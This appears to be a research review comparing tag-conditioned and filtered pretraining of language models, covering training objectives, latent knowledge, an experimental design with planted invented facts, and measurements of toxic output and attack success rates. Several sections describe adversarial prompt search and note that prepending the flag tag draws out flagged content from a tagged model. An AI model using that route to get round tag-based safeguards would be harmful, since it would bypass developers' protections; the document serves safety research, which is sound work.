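# Latent knowledge in tag-conditioned and filtered language models

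## What tagging and filtering do with flagged text

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of a huge corpus, much of it from the web. Some of that text is material the developer doesn't want the model to write, such as insults or people's home addresses. The developer can filter the corpus by deleting this material before training starts. Alternatively, the developer can use tagging, also called conditional training, which keeps the material but marks it with a special symbol so that the model learns to tell it from the rest.

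Tagging and filtering both start with a classifier or word list that flags unwanted parts of the corpus. Those parts are the flagged content, whether or not the developer deletes them. A filtered model is pretrained on the corpus without the flagged content. A tag-conditioned model, or tagged model, is pretrained on the whole corpus with tags in place. The baseline for both is an unfiltered model, which is pretrained on the whole corpus without tags. Filtered and tagged models may look similar in everyday use, since neither produces much flagged content. But the tagged model was trained to predict that content and may still retain information from it.

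### How pretraining works

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the standard account of what a model learns from them. The probability of a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ breaks up into a product,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

so modelling text comes down to predicting each token from the ones before it. At each step of training the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. The gradient is the direction of that adjustment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real text, and training drives it down.

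Facts enter the weights by the same route. A model that has to continue "The capital of Australia is" will predict better if its weights favour Canberra. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked this process in an open model, OLMo-7B, by inserting new facts into its training data. The probability the model assigned to a fact rose right after the update that contained it, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model built up knowledge through many such small gains, each partly forgotten. One flagged sentence therefore has little effect by itself, because how well the model learns a fact depends on how often it receives a gradient from that fact.

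### The two objectives

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wrote the two treatments in a common notation. They divide a document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^{|x|}$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward function $R$ scores each segment, with higher scores for more acceptable text. Ordinary pretraining maximises $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Filtering uses the same objective but sets it to zero for any document whose average score is too low:

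$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = k(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x).$$

Here $k(x)$ is 1 if the average score of the document's segments is above a threshold $t$, and 0 if it is not.

In practice the researchers simply discarded the documents that fell short and went over the remaining ones several times, until they had used up the same budget of training tokens. Conditional training keeps every document and puts a control token $c^i$ in front of each segment:

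$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|}).$$

The control token is the clean tag if the segment's score reaches a threshold and the flag tag if it does not.

Tagging marks individual sentences, while filtering keeps or removes whole pages based on their average score. A long, mostly clean page with one flagged sentence can therefore pass the filter, and the "filtered" model then trains on that sentence without a tag. When a page fails, the filter removes its clean sentences along with the flagged ones.

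### One flagged sentence, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, and the classifier flags the sentence "Doctors treat Corran fever with ulvarin" (both names are invented). The sentence appears on a web page full of medical sentences, just before a harmless last line, "The car park closes at nine."

The unfiltered model gets a gradient from every token on the page. The important one is at the end of the flagged sentence, where the update makes "ulvarin" more probable after "Doctors treat Corran fever with".

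The page's average score falls below the threshold, so the filter removes the whole page from the filtered model's training data. The model trains on neither the flagged sentence nor the text about the car park. If it links Corran fever to ulvarin, it learned the link from another document that the filter missed.

The tagged model is trained on the page with a flag tag before the sentence about ulvarin. It first learns to predict the tag, and so to predict when flagged text is coming. It then learns to predict the words of the sentence, including "ulvarin", just as the unfiltered model did, but with the tag in its context. Next, it learns to predict the clean tag and the line about the car park, with the flagged sentence still in its context. The objective doesn't specifically penalize "ulvarin", even under the clean tag. The word is improbable there only because clean-tagged text seldom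 contains it.

Some methods fall between these two. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in two ways, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but gets no gradient for predicting them. With removal, a placeholder replaces them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) also used loss masking in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, and point out that masked text still shapes the weights. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, so when the model predicts a later unflagged word, the gradient flows back through attention into the model's representation of the flagged words.

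| Treatment | Gradient for predicting "ulvarin" | Gradient for predicting the flag tag | Gradient from the car park line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no tags | Yes | No tag exists | Yes, with the flagged sentence in view |
| Tags on every segment | Yes, after the flag tag | Yes | Yes, with the flagged sentence in view |
| Loss masking | No | No tag exists | Yes, with the flagged sentence in view |
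| Token removal | No | No tag exists | Yes, with placeholders in view |
| Document filtering | No | No tag exists | No |

### Running a tagged model

To get acceptable text from a tagged model, the developer starts generation with the clean tag and blocks the flag tag. For prose, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tags to zero during generation so that neither could appear partway through. For code, where every line has its own tag, they blocked only the flag tag and removed the clean tags afterwards. They also left about 1% of sentences untagged during training so that ordinary untagged text would not be too unlike the training data. The method cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten.

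*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple explanation of why a tag has this effect. A model without tags must infer the type of document from the preceding text, and its prediction is an average over the possible types, weighted by how likely the model infers each to be. If the corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the output towards Reddit. A tag gives the model the document type, so the model no longer has to infer it.

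The clean tag therefore selects one of two distributions that the model has learned. Choosing a starting token changes no weights, so anyone who can run the model with the flag tag in front gets predictions from the distribution it learned on flagged text. Wang and colleagues object that control tokens in general first train a model to generate risky text and only later suppress it, which is a poor defence once the weights are public. Korbak's group described the method more favourably, saying that the tagged model learns from the whole corpus "without learning to regurgitate undesirable content". Judging by the training objective, Wang's description is more accurate, since the loss rewards the model for reproducing flagged text when a flag tag comes first. Neither group measured how much factual detail from flagged text the model retains under the flag tag.

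### From control codes to harmfulness tags

Tags were first used to steer style and subject, not as a safety measure. CTRL, a model from Salesforce with 1.63 billion parameters, took its control codes from structure already in the corpus, such as the name of a Reddit forum or the web address of a page. A user could make up a new address to ask for a new kind of page. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues tagged text by a judgement of its quality instead of by its source. They found that tags worked much better on segments than on whole documents, though their models were small even for the time, at 124 million parameters.

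*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) dropped the clean tag and inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in flagged text only, at a rate of 5% of the sequence length. During generation, its search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations where the harmfulness tag is most probable. The tag is therefore used to detect harmful continuations, whereas Korbak's was used to control which kind of text the model generated. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when in training such measures begin.

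The other line of work aimed to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web address in front of each document and matched the benchmark average of standard training with 33% less data. They computed the loss on the document alone, and for the last 10% of training they left the addresses out so that the model would work without them. A tagged model trained with the tag outside the loss would still learn to predict the flagged text but would get no direct practice in predicting the tag. A final stage that included flagged text without tags would train the model to write that text even when no tag was present. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes a compromise in which the metadata counted towards the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens but not after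 that. The newest version, from Castillo and colleagues in November 2026, replaces the pair of tags with 844 features of meaning and sends them through a separate channel that the text cannot alter.

### Producing, recognising and knowing

"The model avoids medical text" can mean that the model doesn't produce such text in ordinary use, that it can't recognise it (for example, tell a medical passage from one about gardening), or that it doesn't know the facts in it, such as that ulvarin treats Corran fever. Experiments have shown that a model can have some of these abilities without the others.

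Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model (trained it briefly on new data) on profiles of invented authors, with the loss masked on the authors' names. Afterwards the model wrote a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary model and 3.5% before fine-tuning. So a model can know things about people it almost never names. However, the experiment does not show a model learning a fact it was never trained to predict, because only the names were masked and the facts got the ordinary loss.

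Rathi and Radford fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to models trained on filtered data. The probe separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it did in the unfiltered model. Yet the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford suspect that these models only separate tokens they trained on from tokens they did not. Consistent with this suspicion, the probes struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

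*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it. The shortcut available for medical vocabulary does not help much with toxic language, because insults consist mostly of words that also occur in clean text.

### Does a model need to know what it should avoid?

If a model needs to see flagged text to recognise it, deleting that text weakens the model's ability to do so. Jeff Wu described the drawbacks of filtering in a 2021 blog post, *Filtering vs finetuning*, about how to train an anti-racist language model. Even if the developer removes racist documents from the corpus, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model's response then depends on how it generalises from the rest of its training data, and the developer has never decided what that response should be.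 Wu preferred to let the model learn about racism in pretraining and to shape its behaviour later through fine-tuning. In a comparison Wu called very imperfect, parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter the child from it. Wu also expected filtering to become less effective over time, because better models would infer the intent behind a racist essay even if they had seen nothing like it.

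On toxicity and harmful requests, later evidence mostly supports Wu. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on the text their classifier rated safest. After both models had unrelated fine-tuning, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on raw data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it at first but were easier to detoxify, though too much toxic text in pretraining could undo the benefit.

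Wu's argument is much weaker for factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered out text related to biological threats, speculates that this kind of reasoning applies to propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge, but not to facts. Rathi and Radford tested a similar idea by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. It did not need to know any medicine to do this. The result depended on the filtering method, since the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

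### Latent knowledge

Wu's plan deliberately leaves the knowledge in the weights, and so does tagging. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds in its weights but does not show in its default use, which for a tagged model means running under the clean tag. Elicitation is a serious effort to get that information out, for example by changing the tag, showing the model solved examples or reading its activations. The gap between behaviour and knowledge is the difference between what the model shows under the clean tag and what elicitation brings out. Elicitation is different from teaching, which adds new information. If a filtered model can name the treatment for Corran fever only after fine-tuning on a page that mentions ulvarin, it learned the treatment from the fine-tuning and had no latent knowledge of it before.

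*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) traces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2021 contrasted a model that reports what it internally represents with one that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a stricter notion, hidden knowledge, which a model has if some function of its internal computations ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its output probabilities can. Across three models, methods using internal computations found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than methods using output probabilities. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites related work, including evidence that models carry internal signs of error while giving a wrong answer.

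None of that work depends on tags. In a tagged model, some of the gap between what the model knows and what it says may be far easier to close, because a single flag tag in the prompt might be enough. A fact elicited this way would not be hidden in the strict sense, since the output probabilities reveal it, but it would still be latent, because it never appears under the clean tag. The size of the gap is not informative by itself. A filtered model that neither knows about ulvarin nor mentions it has no gap, and neither does an unfiltered model that knows about it and says so when asked.

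## Building models that can be compared fairly

Measuring how much a tagged model has retained requires other models for comparison. The unfiltered model shows how much a model learns from flagged content without tags, and the filtered model shows how much it can learn from the rest of the corpus. The comparison is fair only if the models differ only in how their training treats flagged content. No published study seems to have built such a set of models and tested it fully for latent knowledge, but several experiments have worked out parts of the design.

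### The four models

The researcher runs the classifier over the corpus once and uses the same flags for every model. All the models share the same architecture, token budget and document order. The researcher puts a clean tag or a flag tag in front of each document for the tagged model, and replaces each flagged document with other text for the filtered model.

The fourth model is a random-tag control. It trains on the same text as the tagged model, with the same number of tags of each kind, but the researcher shuffles the tags among the documents so that they carry no information about content. Even meaningless tags might affect learning, because they take up room in the context and the model has to learn to predict them. If the tagged and random-tag models both know less than the unfiltered model by the same amount, the loss comes from having tags at all. If only the tagged model knows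 less, the loss comes from the link between the flag tag and the content.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) used a similar control for fine-tuning, keeping the training prompts but shuffling the choices among them. The closest experiment in pretraining is by Gao and colleagues, who replaced each web address with a meaningless string. The model's average over ten benchmarks was 56.7, the same as with real addresses. But pages from the same site shared a string, so the strings still grouped similar documents. Shuffling tags removes that grouping too, so its effect could be different.

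The researcher also has to decide whether to tune each model separately. Korbak and colleagues chose a learning rate and batch size for each objective, which lets every method perform at its best. Identical settings make a comparison of knowledge easier to interpret, because the learning rate can change how much a model learns from each document.

### Matching the token budget

If flagged content makes up a share $f$ of the corpus, filtering leaves a share $1-f$, and the filtered model runs out of text before using its full training budget. Stopping there would give it less training overall, so a low score on flagged knowledge might only reflect a weaker model. Filling the budget with repeats takes an average of $1/(1-f)$ passes over the remaining text, or about 1.11 when $f$ is 10%.

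Large filtering experiments have mostly repeated some of the remaining text to fill the training budget. In *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword list removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over the rest to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) filled a budget of 500 billion tokens from 453.5 billion unique tokens.

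Repetition this light probably does little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes. However, one of the paper's quality filters keeps only 2.1% of a web crawl, so a model would need nearly 50 passes over the filtered text to train on as much text as in one pass over the full crawl. The paper's experiments also show that the better dataset can depend on model size and training length. On a sample of about 670 million tokens, the smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text once they had trained for long enough.

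New text avoids the repeats but gives the filtered model documents that the others never saw. One version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter replaced the documents it removed from the last stage of training with ones that the keyword list had caught but a finer classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Without such a step, a model filtered for medicine would also see less biology. New text of a similar kind therefore seems the better default, and training a second filtered model on repeats would show whether the choice mattered.

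Tags also use up tokens. One tag per document is negligible, but a tag before every 25-token sentence lengthens the corpus by 4%. The budget should exclude tags, so that the tagged model is trained on as much text as the others.

### Where to put the tags

Sentence tags worked better than document tags for Korbak's group, but they make the comparison uneven if the filter deletes whole documents. A clean sentence in a rejected document would get a clean tag in the tagged model's training data and be missing from the filtered model's. With document tags, the flagged text is exactly the text removed from the filtered model's training data, but the researcher tests tagging in its less effective form. A researcher mainly interested in sentence tags could keep them and filter out individual sentences instead.

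Maini and colleagues tried scattering their harmfulness tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests. Scattered tags suit their search procedure but not a test of knowledge, because the start of a flagged document often contains no tag. If each position has a 5% chance of a tag, the probability that the first 20 tokens contain none is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The model would therefore often learn a fact in the opening sentence as if it were ordinary text.

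### Leaving some text without tags

The unfiltered and filtered models are trained without tags, so a researcher will naturally test them without tags. A model trained with a tag on every document does badly under those conditions. Gao and colleagues trained a model with a web address on every document and then tested it without addresses. Its benchmark average was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for standard training, and its score on a test of common-sense questions fell from 64.8 to 37.2.

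Two remedies raised the average. Leaving the address off 10% of the text throughout training raised it to 56.4, and saving the address-free text for the last 10% of training raised it to 56.7. This final phase kept the same learning-rate schedule and optimizer state, and trained the model on new documents. Extending the phase to 20% of training worked equally well, but extending it to 30% lowered the average to 56.2.

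The final phase works well for general performance, but it would complicate a test of latent knowledge. If the phase includes flagged documents, the model learns their contents without a tag. If it leaves them out, the model trains on no flagged content at the end and may forget some of what it learned, so every other model would need the same break from flagged content. Dropping tags at random throughout training avoids both problems. The researcher can drop them from a small share of both clean and flagged documents, but never from a document that contains a fact on the test.

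Short prompts without a tag may understate what a tag-conditioned model knows. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial grammars, that models trained with metadata were worse than ordinary models at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer.

### How many training runs

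Training the same model twice with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights, gives slightly different results. Gao and colleagues could do only one run per experiment. To estimate the variation, they took one model at 90% of its training and finished training it three times on different data. The ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but single benchmarks varied by up to 0.9. The three runs shared most of their training, so full retraining would probably vary more. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports variation over five seeds, but those seeds affect how the finished model samples its answers, so the reported variation doesn't measure differences from retraining.

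Researchers rarely repeat full training runs because they take so much compute. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU hours to train. For a first comparison, three runs of a small model under each treatment would be more useful than one run of a large model.

### Planting facts, step by step

Real medical facts turn up in news stories, novels and obituaries, so a researcher can't be sure that the filter caught every mention. Planted facts solve this problem. They are invented and appear only in flagged documents, so a model can't learn them anywhere else.

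The first step is to write the fictional documents. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent events, expand each into a sheet of names and details, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. For Corran fever, the sheet would give the treatment (ulvarin), some symptoms, and the town where the disease first appeared.

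Models learn facts better from varied kinds of text. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on new documents, holding the number of tokens fixed. Accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions rose from 34.3% to 37.2% when the model read the original documents repeatedly, and to 42.3% when it instead read blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about them. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the variety. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that bare lists of facts improved question answering the least.

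Next, the researcher checks that nobody could guess the answers. Kirchenbauer's group gave each question to a strong model with and without the source document. For multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that the model could not answer without the document. The researcher also searches the whole corpus for the invented names to catch accidental matches. Lee and colleagues ran a similar search to confirm that their documents were not in the original training data.

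The documents then go into the corpus, flagged by hand so that no classifier error lets one through. They should be spread evenly and sit in the same places for the unfiltered, tagged and random-tag models, because when a model sees a document in training can affect the results. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that marks they hid in training data were easier to detect when the model saw them late in training. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, includes versions that received the inserted text only in one half or one quarter of training.

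The number of documents per fact should vary, since a tag may affect a fact that appears twice differently from one that appears a thousand times. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and held out 10,000 others. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher on questions inserted 4 times than on held-out questions, and 19 points higher on those inserted 144 times. After much more training, the effect was still significant for questions inserted 4 or 144 times but not for those inserted 12 or 36 times, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with. Randomly assigning facts to groups, with a new assignment for each training run, guards against this.

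Finally, some invented facts are left out of every corpus. The score on these held-out facts is the true chance baseline, which can be well above the nominal one. *Deep Ignorance* reports that when three models were given only the answer options from a four-option biology test, all three chose correctly on 32% of the questions. Held-out facts also help identify a model that has learned only the style of the planted documents, not their contents, a problem Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspected in some of their results.

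### A small design with invented numbers

Every number in this design is invented for illustration. A researcher trains models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or 40 million documents. Medical text is the flagged content and makes up 10% of the tokens and 10% of the documents. For the filtered model, 2 billion tokens of new non-medical text replace the medical text. Four treatments with three seeds each make twelve runs. Scaling down the *Deep Ignorance* figure by model size and tokens gives about 80 GPU hours per run.

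The researcher invents 1,250 diseases with one treatment each, and 250 facts about imaginary villages. The village facts are control facts. They appear in clean documents in every corpus and are used to check whether the models learn ordinary facts equally well. Each document has 250 tokens.

| Invented facts | Where they appear | Documents per fact | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 diseases | Flagged documents | 16 | 1 million |
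| 250 diseases | Flagged documents | 64 | 4 million |
| 250 diseases | Flagged documents | 256 | 16 million |
| 250 diseases | Flagged documents | 1,024 | 64 million |
| 250 diseases | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| 250 villages | Clean documents | 256 | 16 million |

The planted documents total 85 million tokens, or about 4% of the flagged content. If a disease has 256 documents, all of them have a flag tag in the tagged model's corpus. In the random-tag model's corpus, about 26 have a flag tag and 230 have a clean tag, so that model should do about equally well under either tag.

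Each question offers four treatments from the same row of the table, so recognizing a name doesn't help a model pick the answer. Guessing scores 25%, and with 250 questions the standard error is 2.7 points. A 3-point difference between two rows in one run would not be evidence of a real difference.

The researcher should train the unfiltered model first, as a pilot. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimated very roughly that their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 0.003% of its training data to learn the facts in one text. The same share of the training data here would be 600,000 tokens, more than twice what the most frequent diseases get. If the unfiltered model scores near 25% on the planted facts, the tagged model has nothing to retain, and the researcher needs more documents per fact.

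### How the comparison goes wrong

**Flagged facts survive in unflagged text.** Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English pages. Bordt and Pawelczyk deleted every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from a training corpus, and a model trained on the remaining text still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Many of these passages were software licences and other boilerplate, so near-copies probably remained. If planted facts leak through the filter, the filtered model scores above the held-out baseline. For example, a score of 35% on planted facts and 25% on held-out ones suggests that some documents slipped through, especially if the score rises with the number of documents per fact. A leak is harder to detect with real medical questions, where it only narrows the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models and makes filtering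 look weaker than it is.

**The filtered model has seen more repeated text.** Extra passes may strengthen what it knows about clean subjects or, if there are many, waste training that benefits the other models. Either way, its score on the control facts will differ from the unfiltered model's, and a general benchmark average may not reveal the problem. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a model trained only on safe text averaged 36.1% over seven benchmarks, close to the 37.2% of a model that had safety measures from the start, including rewritten harmful text. On TriviaQA, a quiz of general facts, the first model scored 6.0% and the second 12.7%. The study did not isolate repetition as the cause, but it shows that models with similar averages can differ widely in factual recall.

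**The tagged model may rarely see the test format under the clean tag.** If most quiz pages in the corpus are medical, the model learns to answer multiple-choice questions mainly after a flag tag. It then does badly on every subject under the clean tag, including the village questions, and switching to the flag tag improves all its scores. A real difference in access to flagged knowledge would not change the village scores. Question-and-answer pages among the planted documents could cause the same problem, so every corpus should also contain harmless quizzes with a clean tag.

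Filtered models can also score lower because they are unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. *Deep Ignorance* tested for this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened to exclude the filtered biology. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% on the biology test, and the filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain it.

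**Post-training teaches the content again.** Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and its example conversations may include medical advice. If they do, the filtered model's score on real medical questions would rise sharply after post-training, while its score on planted facts would stay at the baseline because no ordinary conversation mentions ulvarin. The researcher can rule out better test-taking as the cause by checking that scores on other subjects did not rise as much.

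Post-training can also differ between models. Maini and colleagues added some tagged examples to the post-training of their tagged models only, so that the tag would keep its meaning. That makes sense for a product, but the models then differ in post-training as well as pretraining, when they should differ only in pretraining. Testing the models straight after pretraining avoids the problem, and any later test should use the same post-training data for all of them.

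## Measuring how much flagged text each model produces

The simplest way to compare the models is to sample text from each one, score it with a classifier and compare the scores. This directly measures how the models behave in everyday use. Three groups have published such measurements for tagged or filtered models, covering toxic language, harmful requests, and questions about what an AI system should do.

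### Sampling and scoring

Sampling means drawing tokens one at a time from the probabilities that the model assigns. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable, and a top-p limit drops the least probable ones. Both settings suppress rare output, so they must be the same for every model for the comparison to be fair. Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. They prompted each model with only the marker that opens a document, plus the clean tag for the tagged model.

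Unprompted samples show what a model writes by default, but they contain little text on rare subjects, so the researcher also needs prompts that lead towards the flagged content. For a model that should avoid medicine, the researcher could use "My grandfather came home from the hospital with". The tagged model should get the clean tag before every prompt, because the test measures what it writes in normal use.

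Next, a classifier scores the samples. Korbak's group scored toxicity as the classifier's average probability that a sample was toxic, so a score of 0.0141 doesn't mean that 1.41% of the samples were toxic. They scored the models' output with the same classifier that had flagged the training data. This is convenient, but if the classifier misses a kind of insult, that insult enters the training data as clean text, the model learns to write it, and the classifier misses it again in the output. A second classifier, or a person reading a few hundred samples, would catch some of these cases.

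When the prompts are requests, researchers usually have another language model judge whether the response complies. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the tested model complies with.

### Averages and worst cases

Two models can have the same average toxicity score but behave very differently. For example, one model might produce 1,000 samples that each score 0.01, while another produces 990 that score 0 and ten that score 1. Both average 0.01, but only the second model has produced anything clearly toxic.

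Korbak's group therefore also reported the highest score to expect in a set of 25 samples, and the share of samples above a threshold. The first measure matters because people use a model many times. If a share $p$ of samples is flagged, the chance of at least one flagged sample in $n$ draws is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 25$, this is about 22%.

The number of draws also affects attack success rates. For most attacks, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful if any of five responses complied. Under that rule, a model that complies 10% of the time would have an attack success rate of about 41%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* averaged over five samples, which would give the same model a rate of 10%. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the counting rule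 is the same.

A model may write flagged text even if none appears in a sample. If none of 4,096 samples is flagged, the true rate could be as high as about 0.07% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a service that gives a million responses a day would produce about 700 flagged ones daily.

### Toxicity, personal information and code style

Korbak and colleagues compared tags, filtering and standard training on the same data. They ran three separate tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

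The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with tags, about a 13-fold reduction. The worst cases improved by a similar factor. Filtering did nearly as well. It ranked first or second among the tested methods on all three tasks, and it beat tags on code style. Scores for both methods were still falling when training ended.

Filtering did more damage to general ability. The researchers measured this by calculating how much less probable text written by GPT-3, a much larger model, was under each small model than under GPT-3. By this measure, filtering did the most damage of any method in the personal information and code style experiments. The detector for personal information also flags names of people, places and organisations, so the filter probably removed a lot of ordinary prose. However, this measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3. On a separate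 test of whether the code worked, filtering was the only method that matched standard training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that drew out unwanted text. After ten rounds, the tagged model still scored up to ten times lower than the standard model on toxicity and personal information. But the scores of all the methods were rising with no clear plateau, so the search had not reached their limit.

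Tagging looks less effective when judged by the single worst prompt. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the standard model had an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. The tagged model's score is much lower, but still more than 100 times its score without a prompt. On personal information, the tagged model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the standard model's 0.036. A tagged model can therefore be safer on average and still do worse on the most damaging prompt found. The tagged model always had the clean tag in front and the flag tag blocked, so these tests did not cover the most obvious way to get flagged text out of it.

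Tags also worked better when they were present from the start of training. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout and 0.0018 with tags introduced halfway through. Under adversarial prompting, the model with tags throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with late tags had after one.

### Why the GLUE scores don't measure flagged knowledge

Korbak's group also tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on eight of these tasks and tested it on new examples.

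| Model in the toxicity experiment | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.1 |
| Tags | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 |

The tagged model did about as well as the standard one on GLUE, which suggests that tagging doesn't harm a model's general representations of language. But GLUE can't show whether the tagged model also kept what it learned from the flagged text. None of its tasks test knowledge of that text, and the filtered model, which never trained on the flagged documents, scored within about one point of the others.

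### Harmful requests

Maini and colleagues tested larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and used a broader category of flagged content that included hacking, fraud and violence. Their classifier scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5. Straight after pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the model with their full set of safety measures completed 11%. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, all the models had attack success rates near zero. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the rate for the safety-pretrained models rose only slightly.

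The best-known numbers, including the 38.8% for raw data and 43.8% for the safest text mentioned earlier, come from this last stage, so they partly measure how well refusal training survives further training. Maini's group suggests that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

A difference of five points is modest, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a similar result. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, at least under ordinary sampling. The two papers share most of their authors, data and model design, so the second result isn't independent confirmation. The other models in the second study had also trained on synthetic text about safety, so the safe-only model may have done badly because it lacked that text rather than because it lacked the harmful text.

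### Separating the tag from the synthetic text

The same problem affects the main result on tags. Maini's group report that a model with harmfulness tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, while a model with standard pretraining and tags added only in fine-tuning complied with about 30%. They conclude that tags need to be there from the start, but the two models also differed in ways other than when the tags were added.

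Besides tags, the group had created three kinds of synthetic training text from harmful web pages: educational rephrasings of the pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and moral lessons based on those refusals. They added these step by step to the safest part of the corpus.

| Pretraining text | Harmfulness tags | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | None | 38.8% |
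| Safest text only | None | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rephrased pages | None | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals added | None | 25.1% |
| The same with moral lessons added | None | 20.0% |
| All the synthetic text and tagged harmful text | In pretraining | About 8% |
| Standard pretraining | In fine-tuning only | About 30% |

According to the paper, all its experiments on the number of tags included the synthetic text, and the figure of about 8% matches the 8.4% reported for the complete method. The model with late tags had standard pretraining without the synthetic text. The 22-point difference between the two models therefore reflects both the early tags and a large amount of text about safety.

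The model with all the synthetic text and no tags, at 20.0%, is a better baseline for estimating the effect of the tags. The tagged model's rate of 8% is about 12 points lower, but even this difference probably overstates the effect of the tags themselves. The tagged model also had tagged examples in its instruction tuning, and its low rate probably depends on the search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to a tag. In the follow-up study, early tags helped most with this procedure. A clean test would compare the model at 38.8% with one trained on the raw corpus with tags added and no synthetic text.

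### A closer match, with comments in place of tags

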